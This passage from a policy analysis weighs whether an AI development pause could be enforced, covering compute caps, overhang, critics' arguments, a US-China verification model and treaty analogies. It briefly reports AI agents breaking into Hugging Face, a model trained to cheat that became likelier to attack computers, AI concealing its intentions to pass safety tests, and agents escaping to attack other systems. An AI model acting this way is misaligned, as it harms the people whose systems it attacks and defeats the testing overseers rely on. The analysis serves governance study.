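| R | 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
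| 1,000, with research limits that halve progress | 12.6 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

R would be 1,000 if a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP and a secret group could manage 10^24, roughly what 16 H100 chips can do in four years. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so R is a guess.

Making the cap stricter helps less than slowing research. Reducing the compute available to evaders tenfold adds ln 10 / ln a years, where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. That is 2.1 years if algorithms improve 3x a year and less than seven months if they improve 60x. If limits on research halved algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the cap would last twice as long, whatever the original rate of progress. For this reason, Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

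This choice makes a large difference to the ten-year hardwired pause proposed by the Berkeley professors, whose opinion article calls for no ban on research into training methods. At 3x a year, R would have to start at 3^10, or about 59,000, for the cap to last ten years. At 6x, it would have to start at about 60 million. Their plan would raise R by retiring the chips that can train frontier models, but it would have to retire nearly all of them.

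Research limits would be hard to enforce, though interviews with researchers, as in MIRI's treaty, could help. Few people can advance the frontier, according to *The Closing Window*, so a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence. However, researchers could move to an uncooperative country, and governments might not let inspectors see their classified AI programmes. If AI could do the research itself, monitoring researchers would achieve much less.

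That last possibility became more pressing in November 2026, when METR published a report on how quickly AI research was accelerating. *AI #194* reports that many people changed their forecasts substantially in response, although Mowshowitz thought some had changed theirs too much. If AI doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x a year to 9x, a cap that would have lasted 6.3 years would last 3.1.

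The formula may underestimate how long a cap would last. It assumes that research continues at the pace of a commercial race, but companies would have less reason to fund it if they could not train larger models. It also assumes that new methods work as well on a small cluster as on a large one. At the 1.5x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for small-scale pretraining, a cap with an R of 1,000 would last 17 years.

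Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. It holds U constant, but evaders could buy better chips each year with the same money. If their compute grew by a factor of g each year, the time would be ln R / (ln a + ln g). With algorithms improving 3x a year and computing per dollar growing at Kurzweil's long-run rate of 1.56x, the time would fall from 6.3 years to 4.5.

Evaders could also combine small clusters through distributed training, in which computers in different places work on one model and exchange their results over the internet. If a group could join 1,000 permitted clusters without losing efficiency, it would overcome an R of 1,000 immediately. In practice, exchanging data slows training, but AI companies and smaller groups are publishing ways to reduce the loss. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to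 look for suspicious transfers, though a skilled group might disguise the transfers.

To adjust a cap in time, officials would need to know how fast methods were improving. OpenAI published a record in November 2026 that could help. It covers the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of OpenAI's models in pretraining (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). OpenAI called on other developers to publish theirs and proposed using the results to pace AI development. Perplexity also falls when a developer uses more compute, so officials would also need compute figures to estimate a.

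### Growth that builds up during a pause

Whether governments lift a pause or it fails, developers may have unused chips and methods waiting when it ends. If the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months, it doubles four times during a two-year pause, leaving developers with 16 times as much as they had at the start. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, they improve 9x over the two years, and effective compute grows by a factor of 16 × 9 = 144.

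The result is much smaller if the pause also limits the supply of chips. The second row of the table assumes that developers spend no more on a training run than before but buy better chips, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.5 years.

| What continues for two years | Gain in compute | Gain in methods | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips and research | 16x | 9x | 144x |
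| Better chips on a fixed budget, and research | 1.7x | 9x | 16x |
| Research only, with no chip production | None | 9x | 9x |
| Research at half its usual pace, with no chip production | None | 3x | 3x |

Stopping all chip production would also prevent AI companies from serving more customers. Making inference-only chips instead would largely avoid this problem without adding to the overhang, if nobody could use them efficiently for training.

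Developers would have gained the same 144x over two years without the pause, so an overhang does not by itself put them ahead of where they would have been. The danger is that they would skip the intermediate models, in which they might have discovered faults while the consequences were still small.

Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps. If they doubled it every six months, development would resume at its old pace but stay two years behind where it would have been, and developers could never use all the available chips for training. If they quadrupled it every six months while the supply of chips kept doubling, developers would catch up in two years. But companies with idle chips would press for a faster schedule, and if the treaty collapsed in a dispute, no schedule would apply.

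### Nora Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Overhang is central to a broader argument that AI researcher Nora Belrose made in the 2023 debate. She distinguishes the pause that supporters would choose from the one that governments would probably adopt, which she expects to leave out some countries and exempt chip research. She argues that this kind of pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

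Belrose begins with alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what its operators intend. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so alignment researchers need to try ideas on real models, see what goes wrong and try again. A pause would limit them to existing models. She compares a pause to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and worked largely on theory. She thinks that work achieved very little, and that researchers have since made great progress with practical methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers.

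Belrose's history is a fair warning about theory without experiments, but researchers would have much more to study during a pause in 2026. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially better aligned, and nobody could reasonably say that about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Researchers could spend a long time finding out why those agents behaved as they did and testing remedies on them. Her objection becomes stronger as a pause goes on, because researchers would gradually run out of useful experiments on old models.

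Belrose also thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden progress. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use the older one to check the newer one and have time to correct mistakes. She expects progress to be gradual unless somebody disrupts it, partly because each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement. A pause that exempted hardware would disrupt it, because developers could use all the computing power gained during the pause as soon as it ended. By her calculation, better chips alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

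The expectation of gradual progress looks weaker now that AI does much of the work in AI companies. A pause that stopped AI from automating research could prevent a sudden jump rather than cause one. Belrose referred readers to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on why capabilities tend to improve gradually. By November 2026, Christiano was warning of a severe risk within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if companies moved as fast as they could, and wanted them to pause improvements to frontier algorithms until their security and alignment were ready. Such a pause would reduce one part of the overhang, because researchers would not be accumulating better methods.

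Belrose also argues that development would move elsewhere. Governments outside the pause would recruit researchers who cared less about safety, many of whom could work remotely. Secret laboratories in countries that had paused could rent chips abroad. Developers who stayed within the law would look for loopholes, and safety researchers might need official permission for experiments that could also make AI more capable. How much work would move depends on which states took part and how many chips the others could obtain. The need for permission could delay safety research even in a worldwide pause, unless the rules exempted it.

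Finally, Belrose argues that alignment is easier than pessimists believe. Developers can read and alter every weight in a model, which parents cannot do with the connections in a child's brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction most improves the model's score. Belrose expects it to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan uses capacity without improving the score. If she is right, extra time for safety research is worth less.

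Gradient descent improves a model's score, which may not measure what developers want. In Anthropic's experiment with faulty training environments, for example, rewarding a model for cheating made it more likely to attack other computers. Developers could read all of its weights, but that would have helped only if they knew which ones to change.

### The fear that a pause would never end

Belrose would oppose even a pause that every country joined, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett developed this objection in his contribution to the debate. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining it as legal restrictions that have no predictable end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

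He expects governments to keep extending a temporary pause because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The main worry is that an AI might conceal its intentions well enough to pass every test. If the law required proof of safety before a pause could end, he doubts that developers could supply it within decades. Overhang would make governments more afraid to lift the pause the longer it lasted, because the jump at the end would be larger.

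Matthew Barnett's objection to a long pause is mainly about enforcement. He compares countries that break a pause with tax havens, which profit from low taxes and so persist despite repeated international efforts to close them. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more. In 2023 he estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million and might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. He calculated that even if a ban on better chips made computing 11 times more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress could bring the price back down. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers and suppress research papers everywhere. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades might need a worldwide police state, and that the distrust it created could outlive it.

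The erosion formula supports part of this argument. After t years, governments must either let the pause fail or extend surveillance to smaller computers, and the choice recurs as methods improve. But a pause so hard to enforce is also likely to fail. Matthew Barnett can reply that both outcomes are bad, since a failed pause wastes the effort and wider surveillance takes away people's freedom. He accepts that even a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe. He was unwilling to risk a police state in 2023 because the case for catastrophe then rested on abstract arguments, with little evidence from real systems. There is more such evidence now, although the 2026 break-ins were far from catastrophic.

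A newer argument is that a pause would last because investors would not come back. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy, attributes AI progress to Moore's law and growing investment. It argues that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a period when money and interest disappear, and leave only Moore's law to drive progress. As evidence that investors are easily frightened, it cites the November 2026 crisis over the position of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *AI #196*, the market fell so far that President Trump stepped in to reinstate him.

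If investment collapsed, training compute could grow much more slowly. At recent rates it grows 100-fold in about three years, while at Kurzweil's long-run rate for computing per dollar, the same growth would take more than ten. But wolajacy's account leaves out algorithmic progress, which would continue to some extent on existing chips. Companies that could still sell inference would also keep much of their revenue. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s and returned both times. An AI winter would therefore be more likely to lengthen a pause by years than to make it permanent, and it would make the pause easier to enforce while funding stayed low.

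For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, partly because everyone alive today would eventually die without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines that idea more carefully. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, whereas many people compare it to Russian roulette. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most illnesses, people who died during a delay would lose the chance of a much longer life.

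The paper takes a person-affecting view, counting only the effects on people who already exist. In its simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is 97 per cent, because survivors would live so long. This result is not a recommendation to accept such a risk. The simple model ignores who benefits and treats every added year of life as equally valuable. More detailed models include progress in safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, and the possibility that each extra year matters less than the one before. Bostrom finds that high risks are often still worth taking, and that giving priority to the worst off favours moving sooner.

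A simplified calculation shows why a short pause can make sense even on this view. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose that launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. After a year's wait, 99.25 per cent of people would be alive to benefit, so the chance of success would have to rise from 80 per cent to 80 / 0.9925, or about 80.6 per cent, to make up for the deaths. A year's pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might easily achieve that at first, but once the easier problems were solved and the yearly improvement fell below that level, waiting longer would do more harm than good.

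Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's summary of the best strategy in many versions of the model, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had the capability, then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the actual system, which meets Belrose's objection about old models. But developers would have to create the dangerous model before stopping, a step Peter Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Christiano thinks if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody would quite possibly steal it or the techniques behind it. Bostrom's strategy therefore depends on much better security than AI companies have today.

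The result also depends on whose interests are counted. About two decades earlier, Bostrom considered the same kind of question from a utilitarian viewpoint that included all future people, and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered extinction risk by one percentage point. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to analyse that perspective too but left it out for length, and that a full judgement would have to include other factors. People who care about their grandchildren, or about whether humanity survives, have reasons to wait longer than his person-affecting models suggest.

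Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of an endless pause so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a burning man refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and that those who insist on building it now must think their own generation far more capable of making decisions than any later one. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

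There is some historical evidence for each side. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted about five decades, and the ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three. People did reconsider both, as Grace would predict, but by then many of the people who might have benefited had died. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a long time. Grace doubts that a pause would last for an extremely long time, while Matthew Barnett's definition of an indefinite pause requires only ten extra years. A 30-year pause would be a minor delay in human history but a very serious one for a 60-year-old.

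A pause can also include conditions for ending it. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited version in which one company stops work on capabilities, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its example does not persuade others to stop. Governments could similarly make a pause expire on a fixed date unless they voted to renew it. Such a pause would be less likely to continue through inertia, but a single government might be able to end it by withholding its vote, even if the safety work was unfinished.

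## Can a pause hold between rival states?

A company that stops alone, as Irving proposes, may lose customers. A government has much more reason to refuse, because its country may lose its security by stopping alone. Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that it would hand America's lead in AI to China.

### The race objection

Suppose the United States stopped training frontier models and China continued. Chinese developers already know many of the methods that American companies use, so they could soon catch up. China would then have the best systems for hacking, intelligence and weapons design, and the United States could not be sure of regaining the lead. The world would not be much safer from uncontrolled AI either, because Chinese companies would build the models that American companies had chosen not to build. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.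 Both governments might therefore continue even if each would prefer that both stopped.

John Strand, who owns a computer security company, argues in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. Free Beacon argues that hackers already attack governments constantly, so no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools and hope someone else would punish an attacker. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

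This is a strong case against a long pause by one country. In a joint pause, each country must also be able to detect cheating by the other and act before the breach becomes decisive. The time available for this, called the response window, depends on how far ahead the leader is and how quickly a rival could catch up.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are rough. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rivals. Its figure for the leader's advantage, 4 to 8 months, is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project rather than a measurement.

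The gap in chips is probably much wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's 2024 H200. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. Bessent has an interest in making export controls look successful, but Huawei's own plans also put it years behind Nvidia.

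If Chinese models are only months behind while Chinese chips are years behind, Chinese developers are probably learning a great deal from American ones. Some also rent American chips in other countries. To the extent that Chinese developers depend on discoveries by American companies, they would slow down if those discoveries stopped.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. It covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader would get through this period in 18 months.

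Each country's compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute behind research only doubles its speed. At a fixed level of capability, research speed therefore doubles every year. Research also gets faster as AI becomes more capable.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has developed:

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ · G

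Here G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so diffusion fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed a, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. For example, suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap a month. The follower begins by gaining 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But after six months 31 points still remain, and diffusion now contributes only about 4 points a month. The follower needs 12 months to draw level, twice as long as its original lag.

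Gan took both the 12-month figure and the lag from the AI Futures Project rather than deriving them, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured the real share. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

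On these assumptions, a leader could pause alone for up to a year before its rival overtook it. In Gan's illustration, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if the leader uses a 12-month pause for safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop its programme. If it can't, the pause reduces the chance only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent.

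Slowing down gradually could even make things worse. A limit on the risk the leader may take each month would slow it most towards the end, when its AI was most dangerous, and the follower could then catch up with equally dangerous AI. In the model, one such limit lowers the risk from the leader's AI, considered alone, from 75 per cent to 65, but raises the global risk from 80 per cent to 97. This supports the race objection, because a safety rule that works in one country can increase the danger when a rival ignores it.

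Governments could gain time by slowing the follower. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which roughly represents chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time by 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better protection of research secrets, adds 2.9 months. The model does not include the drawbacks of either measure, and the second would require American researchers to publish less.

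### When both countries would keep a pause

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, so the agreement can last longer than a year. But in Gan's model both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and reaches the leader's level faster. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme, which the main example sets at zero.

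Gan then gives each outcome a value to see whether the two countries would choose to comply. A country's survival is worth 1 point, and strategic control, meaning dominance over its rival, is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both race, each expects half of that control, or 2 points. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5 points.

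| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It cheats and its rival fails to respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race. Inspectors can change that. If a country cheats, they have a constant chance of finding out at any moment, and m is the average number of findings per month. The chance that they find the project within a response window of w months is

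1 − e^(−mw)

If they find it in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat receives only the value of a race. Let C be the value when both countries pause, B the value of a successful breach, and R the value of a race. Cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ (1/w) · ln((B − R) / (C − R))

Since ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383, inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month with a 12-month window. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

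Each country will agree to the pause only if monitoring costs it no more than it gains from cooperating, which is C − R, or 1.5 points. Gan assumes a cost of 27m, so

27m ≤ 1.5, which gives m ≤ 0.056

The two conditions are compatible only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

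| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Most the countries would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

An agreement can last longer if it also commits both countries to the same amount of safety research and inspectors check that they do it. The research makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without increasing the gain from cheating. Gan estimates that cooperation could then be sustained until month 25.5.

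If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be supportable until at least month 31.8. The calculation stops applying then because the example assumes a 36-month pause, and a country that cheated with only about four months left would not have time to catch up before everyone restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not support the agreement even at the start.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

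These dates come from one author's working paper, and Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The values of survival and control are assumptions not based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is also assumed. Several changes to the inputs shift the result substantially.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
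| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control after a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries have equal compute, with the follower six months behind | Never |

The last two rows matter for the United States and China. If China had as much compute as the United States, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so American chip controls may make a joint pause easier to protect. They would give the United States more time to respond if China cheated. But they would also give China a stronger reason to cheat, because a country that expects to do badly in a race gains less from an agreement that preserves its inferior position. A government negotiating a pause could therefore want to keep some of its advantage without making the other side's position hopeless.

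Whether a pause can hold also depends on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. In the game, a race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's simulation of the same scenario the chance is 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably destroy it. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. In a safer scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, each country gains so little from pausing that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

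Even in the main example, the monitoring is weak. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a secret project in time, and finding one would take 31 months on average. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that tried anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10 per cent, inspectors would need to average 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the two countries would be willing to pay for.

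Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but it might not be. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, the follower would get ahead. But in the simulation, the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field. The leader would have reason to fear being overtaken only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack.

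The dates are therefore poor forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the response window shrinks is more reliable, because it holds whenever the follower's research compute keeps growing while both countries' models stay frozen. The window would stop shrinking if governments halted the growth of compute usable for training, a remedy that the main example leaves out but the Berkeley researchers' hardwired pause includes.

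### Plan A's five-year pause

The best-known plan for a joint pause is the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040 Plan A*. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but finds it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted, and the governments' agreement delays it until 2040.

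The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI develop to the level of top human experts, pause it there in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's summary, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Researchers also work openly, which should make it harder for either country to hide a breakthrough. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will cut corners and get ahead.

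In a Semafor interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the United States and China could verify a deal and that a secret project would fall behind. If inspectors could trace nearly all existing chips, a secret project would have very few to work with. Plan A depends on verification because its linchpin, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, is a joint AI regulatory regime.

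Even so, a small hidden share of chips could matter. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, but the follower still catches up in a year because it can also learn from the leader. A country that secretly kept about that share might do the same. Smaller holdings scattered among many owners would be much less useful.

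Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far longer than any period for which Gan finds cooperation supportable. The comparison is inexact because those figures are for a 36-month pause that begins at a lower level of capability. But by 2035 the United States and China might well be close to equal, especially after six years of open research, and near-equality shortens the response window.

For two equal countries, Gan measures the window differently. Suppose a breach becomes decisive once the cheat has made as much progress as it would have made in 12 months at the start of the dangerous period. After d months of pause, a secret project would need

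w(d) = 12 · log2(1 + 2^(−d/12))

months to make that much progress. The result is 7.0 months after one year, 3.9 after two, and about half a month after five. By the end of Plan A's pause, each government would have about 16 days to discover a breach and respond, if compute had kept doubling every six months throughout. A five-year agreement would therefore have to limit the growth of compute, or make very sure that nobody could use the new chips for a secret training run.

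The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the group expects such a pause to collapse within a few years or decades and worries that the race would then resume in even worse political conditions. It also expects the risk of a secret project to grow as the pause continues, which agrees with Gan's result. A planned restart in 2040 avoids the problem of an agreement that nobody knows how to end, but it gives researchers a fixed time to make superintelligence safe, and they might not finish.

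### What nuclear treaties show

An AI pause would have to stop the two leading countries from cheating and keep other countries from taking their place. Nuclear treaties have attempted both. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals through agreements such as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), while the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was meant to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons.

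According to Free Beacon, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby has proposed an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The essay responds that the NPT did not stop four countries beyond the five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. Most South Koreans want their country to develop nuclear weapons, and Japanese politicians openly discuss whether such weapons should play a part in Japan's defence. Free Beacon argues that Israel built its bomb because it was unsure of American support, and that similar doubts seem to lie behind the debates in Seoul and Tokyo. It also argues that the United States is unlikely to be able to offer allies a comparable guarantee that would make them give up powerful AI.

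But the four newcomers are weak evidence that countries ignore treaties they have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, and Israel had probably built its first weapon before the treaty existed. North Korea joined, but it cheated and left in 2003. Almost every other country is a member and has no bomb. American protection helps explain this for Japan and Germany, but hardly for Brazil or South Africa, which gave up nuclear programmes without it.

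Four exceptions may be too many for an AI pause. Another nuclear power makes the world more dangerous, but it does not gain control over the others. If one country outside an AI pause could build superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage, near-universal membership would not be enough. That country would first need advanced chips, however, and the few companies that make them are in countries that could join the agreement. The machines used to make these chips are also much harder to obtain than uranium.

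START is a better model for the relationship between the two main rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first version in 1991, although neither trusted the other. They exchanged detailed data about their missiles and let inspectors visit each other's bases at short notice. By the end of 2001, the United States and Russia had both cut their deployed strategic warheads to the treaty's limit of 6,000. An AI agreement would need all three of the tasks distinguished in a 1989 American assessment of the planned treaty, which Gan cites: collecting information, judging whether a breach is significant, and having countermeasures ready in time.

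A breach of START was also less dangerous than a breach of an AI pause might be. Both countries kept enough weapons to deter an attack even if the other cheated a little. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 extra missiles, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads to retaliate with, even if it had taken a year to notice. In an AI pause, existing models might offer no such protection against a much more capable one.

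Inspections can also reveal more than a country wants its rival to know. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. An inspector in a data centre might learn about military work or a company's methods. Gan's price for monitoring covers only the resources it takes, not this loss of secrecy. Governments that consider the loss serious may refuse monitoring they could easily afford. This is one reason to develop ways of checking what chips do without revealing the models that run on them.

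Even successful inspections may stop when political relations deteriorate. The last START agreement allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, but the two sides suspended them in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, after invading Ukraine, and the treaty ended in 2026. Inspections had taken place for most of the period from 1995 to 2020, far longer than the five years Plan A needs. But missile forces change slowly, so a break of several months in nuclear inspections would matter less than a similar break near the end of an AI pause.

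### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are still a long way from negotiating a treaty like START, but they have begun to discuss AI. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the same arrangements but calls the technology AI rather than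 super intelligence.

The incident channel could help if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. The channel would depend on each government's willingness to report, so it could not replace inspections. McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

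Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control. Shared testing methods could eventually help verify a pause, since inspectors would need to agree on how to recognise a dangerous model. He also said competition would continue. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

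Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an officer who approves whatever an AI recommends looks much the same from outside as one who makes a real decision.

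Both leaders have acknowledged some danger. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump their countries should cooperate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, said AI needed careful watching but rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include a treaty with international inspectors.

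In September, Beijing also dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, so Beijing may have been objecting to its portrayal of China as much as to slower development. Even so, a proposal intended partly to keep China behind gives the Chinese government little reason to join.

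Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their AI talks resemble an early stage of nuclear diplomacy. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to limit strategic weapons in 1972. Their inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases only in 1988. Under Plan A, the United States and China would have three years to move from an incident channel to a verified agreement.

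## Can safeguards and rules be built while development continues?

Even if nobody can pause AI, governments and companies could still write rules, build defences and train officials while development continues. People who favour this approach can accept that AI will keep advancing without concluding that regulation is futile. Moragoda, the former Sri Lankan minister, is one of them. He writes in an NDTV article that governments will have to rethink education and employment, and that societies must decide which decisions should remain with people.

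### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the most detailed case. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show how hard that would be for institutions, they imagine the century after 1925 running ten times faster. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

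Technology would speed up, but people would think no faster and many institutions would keep their usual timetables. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule requiring it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

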